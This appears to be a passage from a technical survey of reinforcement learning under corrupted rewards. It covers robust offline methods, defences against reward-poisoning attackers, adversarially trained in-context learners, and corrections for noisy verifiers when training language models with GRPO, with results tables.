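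Robust IQL makes three changes:

- It rescales the observations so that no single measurement dominates.
- It replaces the squared error with the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Beyond a threshold δ, a larger error pulls no harder on the fit. If δ is 1, an error of 30 has the same pull as an error of 1.
- It trains three or five Q-functions and uses a low quantile of their predictions, which lowers the estimate where they disagree. The policy then gives the action less weight. With the paper's settings, lowering an action's apparent advantage by 0.5 cuts its weight to 22%.

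The third change is a form of uncertainty weighting, while the Huber loss reacts to the size of the error. In tests of the separate components, the Huber loss helped more than the quantile against corrupted rewards but less against corrupted observations and actions.

The next table gives the results when 30% of rewards were corrupted, either replaced with random numbers from −30 to 30 or reversed in sign. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Plain imitation copies the recorded actions without using the rewards, so corrupting them doesn't affect it.

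| Task and attack | Plain imitation | MSG | UWMSG | IQL | Robust IQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, random | 35.8 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 43.6 |
| Walker2d, random | 16.0 | 18.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 83.2 |
| Hopper, random | 19.5 | 24.9 | 61.0 | 69.7 | 84.8 |
| HalfCheetah, reversed | 35.8 | 47.7 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Walker2d, reversed | 16.0 | 9.6 | 52.9 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| Hopper, reversed | 19.5 | 22.6 | 23.6 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

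Uncertainty weighting (UWMSG) improved MSG in five of the six tests and made it worse on HalfCheetah with reversed rewards. But IQL with no added defence beat UWMSG in four tests and had a higher average under both attacks. Yang and colleagues suspect that UWMSG's explicit estimates of uncertainty are unstable. Robust IQL improved on IQL by an average of 11 points under random corruption and 7 under reversal. The Hopper gains are uncertain because the scores varied widely over only four runs.

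The gain was larger where the undefended agent failed. When the reversed rewards were also doubled, IQL scored 22.9 on Walker2d and Robust IQL 81.1. In four maze tasks that reward the agent only for reaching the goal, with 20% of rewards corrupted, IQL averaged 5.6 and Robust IQL 33. But with datasets that were half expert demonstrations, the two methods scored almost the same on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

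Li and others observed in 2023 that offline algorithms tend to withstand smaller random false rewards, so Yang and colleagues used false rewards as large as 30. As in Maity and Mitra's tests, many of these values stand out from the true rewards, and no baseline simply clipped them, so it is unclear how much of the gain could have come from clipping alone.

The theory behind IQL's robustness is weaker in one respect than the theory of uncertainty weighting. The loss from corruption scales as √(ζ/N), where N is the number of samples, and the proof assumes that the learner has already found the correct optimal values. However, the theory also covers corrupted observations and actions, and the algorithm needs no estimate of ζ.

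Robust IQL still needs tuning. The best δ under reward corruption ranged from 0.1 to 3, depending on the task and attack. The paper describes small values of δ as making the loss more like a squared error, but its formula implies the opposite. Under mixed corruption, a low quantile (0.1) worked best, and increasing the number of Q-functions from three to five helped more on Walker2d than on Hopper. Robust IQL needs little more computation than IQL, taking 9.2 seconds per training epoch compared with 8.7 for IQL and 12.0 for MSG.

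### Later offline methods

The Decision Transformer, a model that predicts the next action from the preceding sequence and the total reward still to come, did well in the same tests without any defence. On Hopper, it scored 78.0 with random rewards and 68.6 with reversed ones, beating IQL both times. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* that it also beat earlier robust methods when only a tenth of the recorded episodes were available.

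The Robust Decision Transformer predicts rewards as well as actions, and multiplies each squared error by exp(−β × error²). With β = 1, an error of 1 keeps 37% of its weight and an error of 2 keeps 2%. The method also replaces samples in the dataset that have extreme errors with the model's own predictions, much as a reward critic would. The weighting can fail when a false reward has few neighbours, which is where uncertainty weighting is most cautious, because the network may learn to predict that reward closely and give it nearly full weight. The robust version improved on the plain one by 29% across corrupted states, actions and rewards.

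*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) also uses uncertainty, but with a Bayesian method, and its tests also include large random rewards and reversed ones. Two later papers build on Robust IQL, but their clearest results are for corruption of data other than rewards. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) continues training in the environment after learning from a dataset, and reports an average gain of about 17% over a version based on Robust IQL. Its tests of mixed and adversarial attacks on Hopper used corrupted dynamics. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) trains the networks to find parameters where small changes raise the loss only slightly. This raised Robust IQL's score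 on HalfCheetah with corrupted observations from 26.0 to 33.7.

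## Working back from the attacker's strategy

Uncertainty weighting protects against any attacker with a limited budget, whatever the attacker's goal. A defender who knows that goal can infer something about the true rewards from the tampered ones. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) base a defence on this inference in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular policy, the *target policy*, and changes the rewards as little as possible to achieve this. The agent receives a complete table of altered rewards and knows how its actions lead from state to state.

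### The two optimisation problems

A policy's *score* is its expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale as a single reward. Let R be the true rewards and R̂ the altered ones. The attacker knows R and the environment, and solves

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to: score of target under R̂ ≥ score of any other policy under R̂ + m

Here ‖R̂ − R‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in reward, and m is the *margin* by which the attacker wants the target policy to outperform the others. The constraint covers deterministic policies, but the attacker needs to check only those that differ from the target in a single state. An undefended agent optimises R̂ and so adopts the target policy.

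The defender sees R̂ but not R. It can identify the target, which is simply the best policy under R̂. It then solves

maximise over policies π: the lowest score of π under any R that the attack would have turned into R̂

The assumption that the attacker makes the smallest possible change limits which true rewards the defender has to consider.

### An example with three actions

Suppose there is one state and three actions, A, B and C, with true rewards of 10, 4 and 3. The attacker wants the agent to choose C, and wants C's reward to exceed the others by at least 1. C's reward starts 7 below A's and must end up 1 above it, so the attacker has to change the difference between them by 8. Splitting this change equally keeps the sum of squared changes as small as possible, so the attacker lowers A's reward to 6 and raises C's to 7. B's reward is already low enough, so the attacker leaves it at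 4.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Observed reward | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Probability under the defence | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The defender sees rewards of 6 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C. If it knows that the margin is 1, it can infer that the attacker had no reason to change B's reward, which is 3 below C's. A's reward is exactly 1 below C's, so the attacker may have lowered it. The true rewards must therefore be 6 + x for A, 4 for B and 7 − x for C, where x is at least 0 and unknown to the defender. In this case x is 4.

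If the agent chooses the actions with probabilities a, b and c, its average true reward is

6a + 4b + 7c + x(a − c)

When c is larger than a, a large enough x makes the average true reward arbitrarily low, so the defender needs a to be at least c. In the worst case x then contributes nothing, and the defender does best by splitting evenly between A and C. This split gives an average true reward of 6.5 for every possible x. The undefended agent gets 3 and the best policy gets 10, so the recovered share is (6.5 − 3)/(10 − 3), or one half.

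Always choosing A would have earned 10, which is 3.5 more than the defence earns here. A's worst case is 6, which occurs if x is 0 and there is no tampering, and the defence raises that worst case by 0.5. A defender who was fairly sure of an attack would do better to choose A.

The choice is harder when several actions tie for second place. In a seven-action example, Banihashem and colleagues' attacker lowers the rewards of two good actions and raises the target's reward until both trail it by the margin. The defence chooses uniformly among the three and earns 22/3, or about 7.3. The target earns 3 and the best action earns 10, so the recovered share is 0.62.

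### Several states

With more states, the attacker can make a policy look worse by changing rewards anywhere that policy goes. A policy's *occupancy*, ψ, lists the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The policy's score is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward.

The defender looks at every policy that departs from the target in one state, and keeps those whose observed score is exactly m below the target's. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the possible true rewards are

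R = R̂ + Σ xᵢ (ψᵢ − ψ_target), with every xᵢ ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the policies it kept. In the three-action example, this adds x to A and subtracts it from C. As before, the defended policy must not lose when any xᵢ grows, so its occupancy must satisfy

(ψᵢ − ψ_target) · ψ ≥ 0 for every i

The defender picks the policy with the highest observed score among those that meet these conditions. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. Solving it for a chain of 100 states took 1.8 seconds on a laptop.

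The defended policy's true score is therefore guaranteed to be at least its observed score, whereas the target policy has no such guarantee. The defender can compute the observed score, so it knows a lower bound on the defended policy's performance without seeing any true rewards, and no other policy has a higher guaranteed bound.

A defence with a high floor can still do worse than no defence. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in an earlier preprint under the same title, compared the two. When actions don't affect which state comes next, the defence roughly halves the loss from a large attack, as it did in the three-action example. When actions do affect later states, the target policy sometimes benefits more than the defended one from an increase in some xᵢ. The defence can then do worse than the target policy by an arbitrarily large amount, under true rewards that are consistent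 with everything the defender sees.

The guarantee also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the defender can solve a similar problem. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, some environments allow no guarantee. The defender may know only that the attacker's measure belongs to a broad family, which includes the first two measures but not the largest change. The defender can then still get a guaranteed minimum by avoiding the target's action in every state, because the attacker never raises the rewards of the other actions and their true rewards are therefore at least what the agent observes. In this case, finding the policy with the highest guaranteed minimum is computationally intractable in general.

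### When the margin is unknown

A defender who doesn't know m can assume an upper limit on it. If the limit is high enough and the attacker has changed anything, the smallest observed gap between the target policy and a policy that differs from it in one state equals m. The defender can then work out m from the table and use the same defence as if they had known it.

If the limit is below m, the observed gap looks too wide for an attack to have caused it, so the defender concludes that the rewards are genuine and adopts the target policy. In the three-action example, a defender who assumes a margin of at most 0.5 sees C leading by 1, chooses C and earns 3, which makes the recovered share zero.

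A very high limit can lower the defender's reward when nobody attacks. With the true rewards of 10, 4 and 3, A leads B by 6. A defender with a limit of 6 or more suspects that B is really the best choice, so it splits its choices between A and B and earns 7 instead of 10. With a limit below 6, it would keep choosing A. With one state, the loss on genuine rewards can't exceed the assumed limit.

An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it. If the defender allows for margins up to 2, an attacker who wants a margin of 3 changes A to 5 and C to 8. This raises the total change by 25%, from 5.7 to 7.1, and defeats the defence completely. Nika, Singla and Radanovic, in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, respond by adjusting the defence's setting over repeated rounds.

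### Experiments and noise

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on three small environments where each action fails 10% of the time and sends the agent to a random state. The simplest is a chain of four states in which the attacker wants the agent always to move right. With a margin of 0.1 and an assumed limit of 0.2, the true score was −0.42 for the target policy, 0.03 for the defended policy and 0.34 for the best policy, so the defence recovered 59% of the gap between the target and best policies. The defended policy's observed score was also 0.03, so the certificate was exact.

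The other two environments are a navigation task with nine states and two actions, and a grid with 18 states and four actions, where entering some cells carries a 10-point penalty. In the navigation task, the target policy scored −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. On the grid, they scored −1.75 and −0.70. Banihashem and colleagues varied both the true margin and the assumed limit from 0.1 to 0.9, and found a clear improvement over the target policy whenever the limit was at least as large as the margin. They show the defended scores as shades on a chart, and the highest values marked on its scales are 0.30 for navigation and −0.8 for the grid. If the best defended scores are near those values, the recovered shares are about 0.8 and 0.9.

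The defence relies on exact ties, which noise destroys. In the seven-action example, the attacker leaves two good actions tied at 7. If noise turns these into 7.03 and 6.98, the defender suspects only the first. The researchers tested this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, either to the true rewards before the attacker used them or to the altered rewards before the defender saw them. The true margin was 0.1, and the assumed margin had no limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the defended policy beat the target policy in both tests, but noise after the attack did more harm.

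By default, the defender counted gaps as equal if they differed by no more than 0.0001. Raising this tolerance to 0.1 made the defence more robust to noise, which is present in any learner that estimates rewards from experience. But the higher tolerance can lower the score on exact rewards, because the defender may suspect actions whose rewards weren't tampered with. The method also needs the full transition probabilities and a table of every state and action, so in its present form it can't protect the neural-network agents that other defences were tested on.

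### An attacker who wastes some effort

The certificate does not hold if the attacker makes a larger change than necessary. In the three-action example, suppose the attacker also raises B from 4 to 6 and lowers A slightly further, to 5.9. The defender now sees 5.9, 6 and 7. B trails C by exactly 1 and A trails C by slightly more, so the defender concludes that the attacker pushed B down. It splits its choices between B and C and expects to earn at least 6.5, but earns 3.5. The recovered share falls from 0.50 to 0.07, while the total change grows by only 7%.

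Assuming a wider range of attackers would avoid this mistake, but the set of possible true rewards would soon become too large to guarantee anything. A learner can instead train against attackers that have learned which attacks work.

### Training the learner and its attackers together

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) applies this idea to an *in-context learner*, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) trained on many related tasks. In a new task, it chooses each action by reading the record of its actions and rewards so far. Its parameters stay fixed, so it learns about the task only from this record. An attacker can therefore mislead it after training has finished by altering the rewards in the record.

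Their starting point is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict a task's best action from a record of play. They add a second stage of training on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In every round:

1. The learner plays each task while the attacker alters a fixed share of the rewards.
2. Each attacker adjusts its changes to lower the learner's true reward, and pays a penalty if they exceed a budget.
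3. The learner trains to predict the truly best action from the corrupted record.

The main test is a choice among five actions, repeated 500 times. The true average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker alters 40% of the rewards by adding a fixed amount for each action, with a budget of 3. It could use the whole budget on one action and shift that action's average by 1.2, which is more than the range of true averages.

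Sasnauskas and colleagues compare the result with the ordinary transformer and with four hand-designed algorithms. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is best, given the rewards so far. UCB adds a bonus to the average reward of actions it has rarely tried. The robust version of Thompson sampling allows for corruption, and that of UCB uses a trimmed mean. The table gives the regret over the 500 choices, measured in true rewards. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

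| Algorithm | Attacker trained against this algorithm | Attacker trained against the robust transformer | Random attack | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust transformer | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | 59.4 | 63.6 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 106.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 102.9 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 104.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
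| UCB with trimmed mean | 82.5 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Against attackers trained to beat it, the robust transformer recovered 76% of what the ordinary one lost. These attackers came from a separate training run, so they were new to it. Even after tuning, the hand-designed robust algorithms barely improved on their ordinary versions. At its recommended settings, robust Thompson sampling did worse than the ordinary version.

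The trimmed mean failed because it discarded too many of the high genuine rewards. If all the false rewards are low, dropping 40% from each end removes them but also removes the highest 40% of all rewards, leaving only the lowest third of the genuine ones. Their average is about 0.33 too low, easily enough to make a good action look mediocre. The differences between methods were smaller at lower rates of corruption. When attackers altered 10% of the rewards, the robust transformer had a regret of 14.1, the trimmed mean 18.9 and the ordinary transformer 22.2.

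The robust transformer also had information that the hand-designed algorithms lacked. It had trained on attacks with the same budget and share of altered rewards as those in the test, and on tasks from the same distribution, so it could learn which average rewards were plausible. Sasnauskas and colleagues give this prior knowledge as a reason for its lead. The lead was largest in a test with ten actions whose average rewards all depend on the same two hidden numbers. The robust transformer's regret there was 2.5, compared with about 37 for the best hand-designed algorithm. An attacker probably finds it hard to fake a consistent set of rewards in that setting.

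### How far the training carries over

The random attack is untrained and adds an arbitrary fixed amount to each action's rewards. It hurt the robust transformer more than the trained attackers did, and under it all but one of the hand-designed algorithms had clearly lower regret than the transformer. Evidently, a learner that resists trained attackers well may not resist simpler attacks especially well.

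Attackers that adapt during play were a bigger problem. Sasnauskas and colleagues gave the attacker its own transformer, which uses the record to choose each change.

| Algorithm | Adaptive attacker | Fixed attacker | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust transformer, trained against fixed attackers | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| Robust transformer, trained against adaptive attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
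| Ordinary transformer | 97.9 | 61.6 | 12.1 |
| UCB with trimmed mean | 85.1 | 88.4 | 15.8 |

Training against fixed attackers gave almost no protection from adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attackers did protect against them, but it raised regret in the other two columns. The adaptive results varied a lot between runs, with margins of error of around 20 for most algorithms, but this variation is too small to explain the gap between 88 and 37.

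The method also worked in larger environments, with smaller gains. In a grid with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, attackers trained against the ordinary transformer cut its reward from 307 to 144 per episode. The robust transformer earned 268 under the same attack and 267 with no attack, so it recovered 76% of the loss but earned 13% less than the ordinary one when the rewards were clean. Natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm with no defence, earned between 228 and 244 under every attack and 242 without one. It needed 100 episodes of practice in each new grid, whereas the transformers started without any. In a 3D task where the agent sees only images, the robust transformer earned 105 under attack, compared with 81 for the ordinary one.

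Banihashem and colleagues' defender never sees a true reward, but the robust transformer must train on clean tasks, and someone must supply the best action in each. Replacing 30% of those actions with the second-best one raised the transformer's regret from 24 to 41 under attack and from 13 to 26 without an attack.

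## Correcting verifier errors when training language models

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems or write programs often gets its reward from a *verifier*, a program or second model that marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Verifiers make mistakes. A program that compares text may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2, and a language model judging answers may accept a wrong one that sounds confident. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. They report that on one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

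These error rates give J = 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. The surrogate reward (observed − p)/J can be applied directly to a verifier's reward, which has only two levels, but the usual training algorithm for these models cancels the correction.

### The group-relative update

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each question, often 8 or 16. The verifier marks each one, and the algorithm converts the marks into *advantages*:

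advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It clips each update to limit sudden changes in probability and applies a penalty with weight β if the model drifts too far from a reference copy. GRPO uses the group's mean as the baseline, so it needs no separate value function.

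Suppose the model writes four answers and the verifier accepts only one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the accepted answer has an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5. The table shows what happens if the learner first either replaces the rewards with surrogates for p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, or multiplies them by 10 and adds 3.

| Reward used | Accepted answer | Each rejected answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
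| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Surrogate | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Observed × 10 + 3 | 13 | 3 | 5.5 | 5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Subtracting the mean removes any added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor. The surrogate changes the reward only by a constant and a factor, so when J is positive, the model learns exactly what it would have learned without the correction. A negative J would reverse the signs of the normalised rewards. A correction for positive J therefore has to come after this normalisation or replace it.

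### The backward and forward corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two corrections to replace it. The *backward correction* is the surrogate reward. The learner subtracts the average surrogate reward of the other answers to the same question from each answer's surrogate reward, then divides the result by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. In the four-answer example, with a divisor of 1, the accepted answer gets 1.29 + 0.14 = 1.43 and each rejected answer gets −0.14 − 0.33 = −0.48 (computed from unrounded values).

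The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate q. It multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by

weight = observed reward − (1 − q)

With q = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a weight of 0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. A correct answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With p = 0.1, a wrong answer's average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update pushes down only wrong answers, which makes correct ones more likely because probabilities add up to 1. The paper proves that the expected update points in the same direction as one based on true rewards and is J times as large. The method never divides by J, so it avoids the large variance that the backward correction has when J is small.

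Both corrections change training less than their formulas suggest. In the backward correction, subtracting the other answers' average removes p, leaving the ordinary difference in rewards divided by J. The forward correction subtracts the constant 1 − q from every reward, which doesn't change the expected update of a basic policy-gradient method. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the constant still matters in practice because of clipping, the β penalty and the small number of answers per question. If the verifier rejects all four answers, for example, GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction gives each answer a weight of −0.8.

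### Estimating the false-negative rate by appeal

To estimate q, the learner sends a random sample of about 10% of the checker's rejections to TinyV, a small language model that marks them again. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 620. TinyV re-marks 62 of the rejected answers and overturns 10, so the learner estimates that the checker wrongly rejected about 100. The estimate of q is 100/(400 + 100) = 0.2. The learner updates this estimate after every training step and smooths it over time.

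This calculation assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV also accepted 5% of the 520 wrong answers among the rejections, the estimate would rise to about 0.24. The appeals take little compute. One training run needed 8,255 of them, and TinyV overturned 27% of the rejections it examined.

### Results with injected errors and real checkers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, the researchers trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and averaged their scores over six sets of mathematics problems. They first flipped rewards at random with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. Both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards.

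A harder test violated the assumption of class-conditional noise by making the false-negative rate depend on the answer's format. The rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 20.3% of the problems before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training. The backward correction raised the score to 31.2%, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The paper gives no clean-trained score for this test, but the same model scored 31.6% when trained on the ordinary checker's marks. If those marks count as clean, the recovered share was 0.97 for the backward correction and slightly above 1 for the forward correction.

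That gain is surprisingly large, because even in the worst format a right answer earned an average reward of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.20, so the model should still have learned something useful without a correction. In a separate check on Llama-3.2-3B, uncorrected training with noisy rewards also cut the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9, while both corrected versions stayed near 74. Such broad damage suggests that the uncorrected runs became unstable, so the corrections may have helped by stabilising training rather than by removing bias.

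Gains were smaller with real errors. In the next table, "judge" means that a language model supplied every reward, and "appeals" means that TinyV rechecked some rejections but the learner made no forward correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
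| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction improved on the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Gupta and Joshi report 1.2 to 2.8 points, and an uncorrected score of 20.4 instead of 17.6 in the format test, possibly because they used an earlier version of the paper. The gains varied between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 5 points on each of two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, but lost about a point on two other benchmarks. The correction slightly lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

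Part of the improvement may have little to do with error rates. The forward version drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, while the versions it was compared with keep it. In the test with injected errors, its score barely changed when the researchers used values of q near the true one. A run with the same update and an arbitrary q would have shown how much the estimate of q contributes.

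### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* keeps the surrogate and corrects the normalisation. It also covers Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

For Dr. GRPO, the learner only has to replace the rewards with surrogates. Subtracting the mean cancels p, so each advantage is the uncorrected advantage divided by J. This is equivalent to training on the uncorrected rewards with the learning rate divided by J and the penalty weight β multiplied by J. At p = 0.4 and q = 0.5, the correction makes the reward ten times stronger relative to the penalty. A developer could make the same change by tuning the learning rate and β, without knowing either error rate.

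For ordinary GRPO, the learner divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. It takes the variance of the surrogates and subtracts the part that flips are expected to add:

Z = variance of surrogates − [m q(1 − q) + (1 − m) p(1 − p)] / J²

Here m is the group's mean surrogate, which estimates the share of right answers. In the four-answer example, the variance is 0.51 and the expected contribution of the flips is 0.21, so Z is 0.30. Dividing by √Z = 0.54 gives advantages of 1.97 and −0.66 instead of 1.5 and −0.5. The estimate is unreliable for small groups. If the verifier accepts one answer out of 16 at the same error rates, Z is negative, and the method replaces it with a very small positive number. Dividing by its square root can then make the update very large.

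The researchers measured the verifier's error rates on a labelled calibration set. They set aside 20% of the training questions, corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers or inserting bugs, and counted how often the verifier misjudged each half. In their main test, on the school-level word problems of GSM8K, the calibration set had about 1,494 examples, enough to estimate J to within about a quarter of its value with 95% confidence. The estimate may not hold during training, though, because a deliberately corrupted answer may be easier to spot than a mistake the model makes itself.

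### Results for noise-corrected GRPO

The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with Dr. GRPO on randomly flipped rewards. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3 and Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7.

| p and q | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Recovered share | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 0.21 | 60.1 | 70.6 | 1.87 |
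| 0.1 and 0.2 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 0.36 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 1.91 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 0.55 | 53.0 | 68.5 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 0.50 | 50.2 | 54.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 0.31 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 0.12 |

Three of Llama's recovered shares exceed 1, meaning the model did better when trained on corrected noisy rewards than on clean ones. The researchers suggest that the correction can also act as regularisation, helping the model do better on problems it hasn't seen. Alternatively, the clean-trained score may have been low by chance. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the correction recovered 25% to 44% of the performance lost to noise for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-3B lost less than 2 points to the noise, so there was little to recover.

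The researchers then replaced the injected errors with those of two real reward models, whose scores they converted to 0 or 1. The Llama-based model had p = 0.22 and q = 0.32. AceMath rarely accepted wrong answers (p = 0.02) but rejected many right ones (q = 0.39).

| Trained model and algorithm | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | Llama-based | 72.6 | 74.9 |
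| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | Llama-based | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Llama-based | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | AceMath | 72.4 | 75.2 |

The largest gain, 6.7 points, closed about half the gap between Llama's uncorrected score and the 65.7 it reached with clean rewards. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a reward model with p = 0.53 and q = 0.23 left little signal. The correction raised accuracy there from 9.0 to 10.5 for Qwen and from 8.6 to 8.7 for Llama.

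*Noise-corrected GRPO* also tests GRPO with surrogates but with the usual division by their standard deviation. By the paper's own argument, this should be equivalent to making no correction. With the Llama-based reward model, that version scored 72.8, compared with 76.5 for the uncorrected run. The difference probably reflects variation between runs, although the paper presents it as evidence that the method needs both the surrogate and the adjusted variance. Only two of the six gains in the table are larger than this 3.7-point difference.

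### When the answer key is wrong

A verifier can also compare answers correctly but use a wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case after several papers had reported that models learn well from bad labels. In one, Shao and others (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were supposedly all wrong, and it scored within 5% of a model trained on clean data on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

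Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those "wrong" labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and sometimes the software had failed to recognise two forms of the same answer. To remove such labels, they took four steps:

1. They had GPT-5 Pro, a large language model, list every valid answer to each problem.
2. They used symbolic mathematics software to compare each "wrong" label with that list.
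3. They had GPT-5 check the labels that still seemed wrong, in case the software had missed an equivalent form.
4. They inspected 100 results by hand, added any errors they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

The final sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The filtering removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. Mistakes by GPT-5 Pro could do little harm here, because wrongly removing a label only makes the dataset smaller.

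After training on this cleaned-up set of wrong answers, the model scored lower than it did after training on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on problems from AMC, another American contest. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Smaller proportions of wrong labels also lowered scores, starting with a 1.5-point drop when 10% of the labels were wrong.

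### Five algorithms at 50% noise

Zhu and Kang then mixed right and wrong labels equally and compared ordinary GRPO with five alternatives:

- **Dr. GRPO** omits the division by the standard deviation.
- **TIS**, truncated importance sampling, allows for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. In this test, it also skipped groups whose answers all had the same reward.
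- **DAPO** skips such groups too, and lets an answer's probability rise further than it can fall in one update.
- **SAPO** adapts the limits on each update to the group's results.
- **The forward correction** received the true noise rates, so estimation errors could not hold it back.

Of the five methods, only the forward correction is designed for false rewards, although other researchers had suggested that changes to clipping might also help. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, though a method could have done so on a single benchmark. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean labels. When given several attempts per problem, models trained with any of the five methods solved no more problems than models trained with ordinary GRPO.

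### Real errors in database queries

The wrong mathematics labels were artificial, so Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by human annotators. They used BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that should answer them. One researcher proposed corrections to a random sample of 600 training examples and a second checked them, and together they corrected errors in 372 examples (62%). A model earned a reward of 1 if its query returned the same result as the reference query, 0 if it didn't, and −1 if it failed to mark its solution.

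They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected examples, and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Training on the original examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. With the forward correction, the models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than with clean training. GPT-OSS-120B did clearly worse with the correction than with ordinary GRPO, so its recovered share was negative.

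### Why the two sets of results differ

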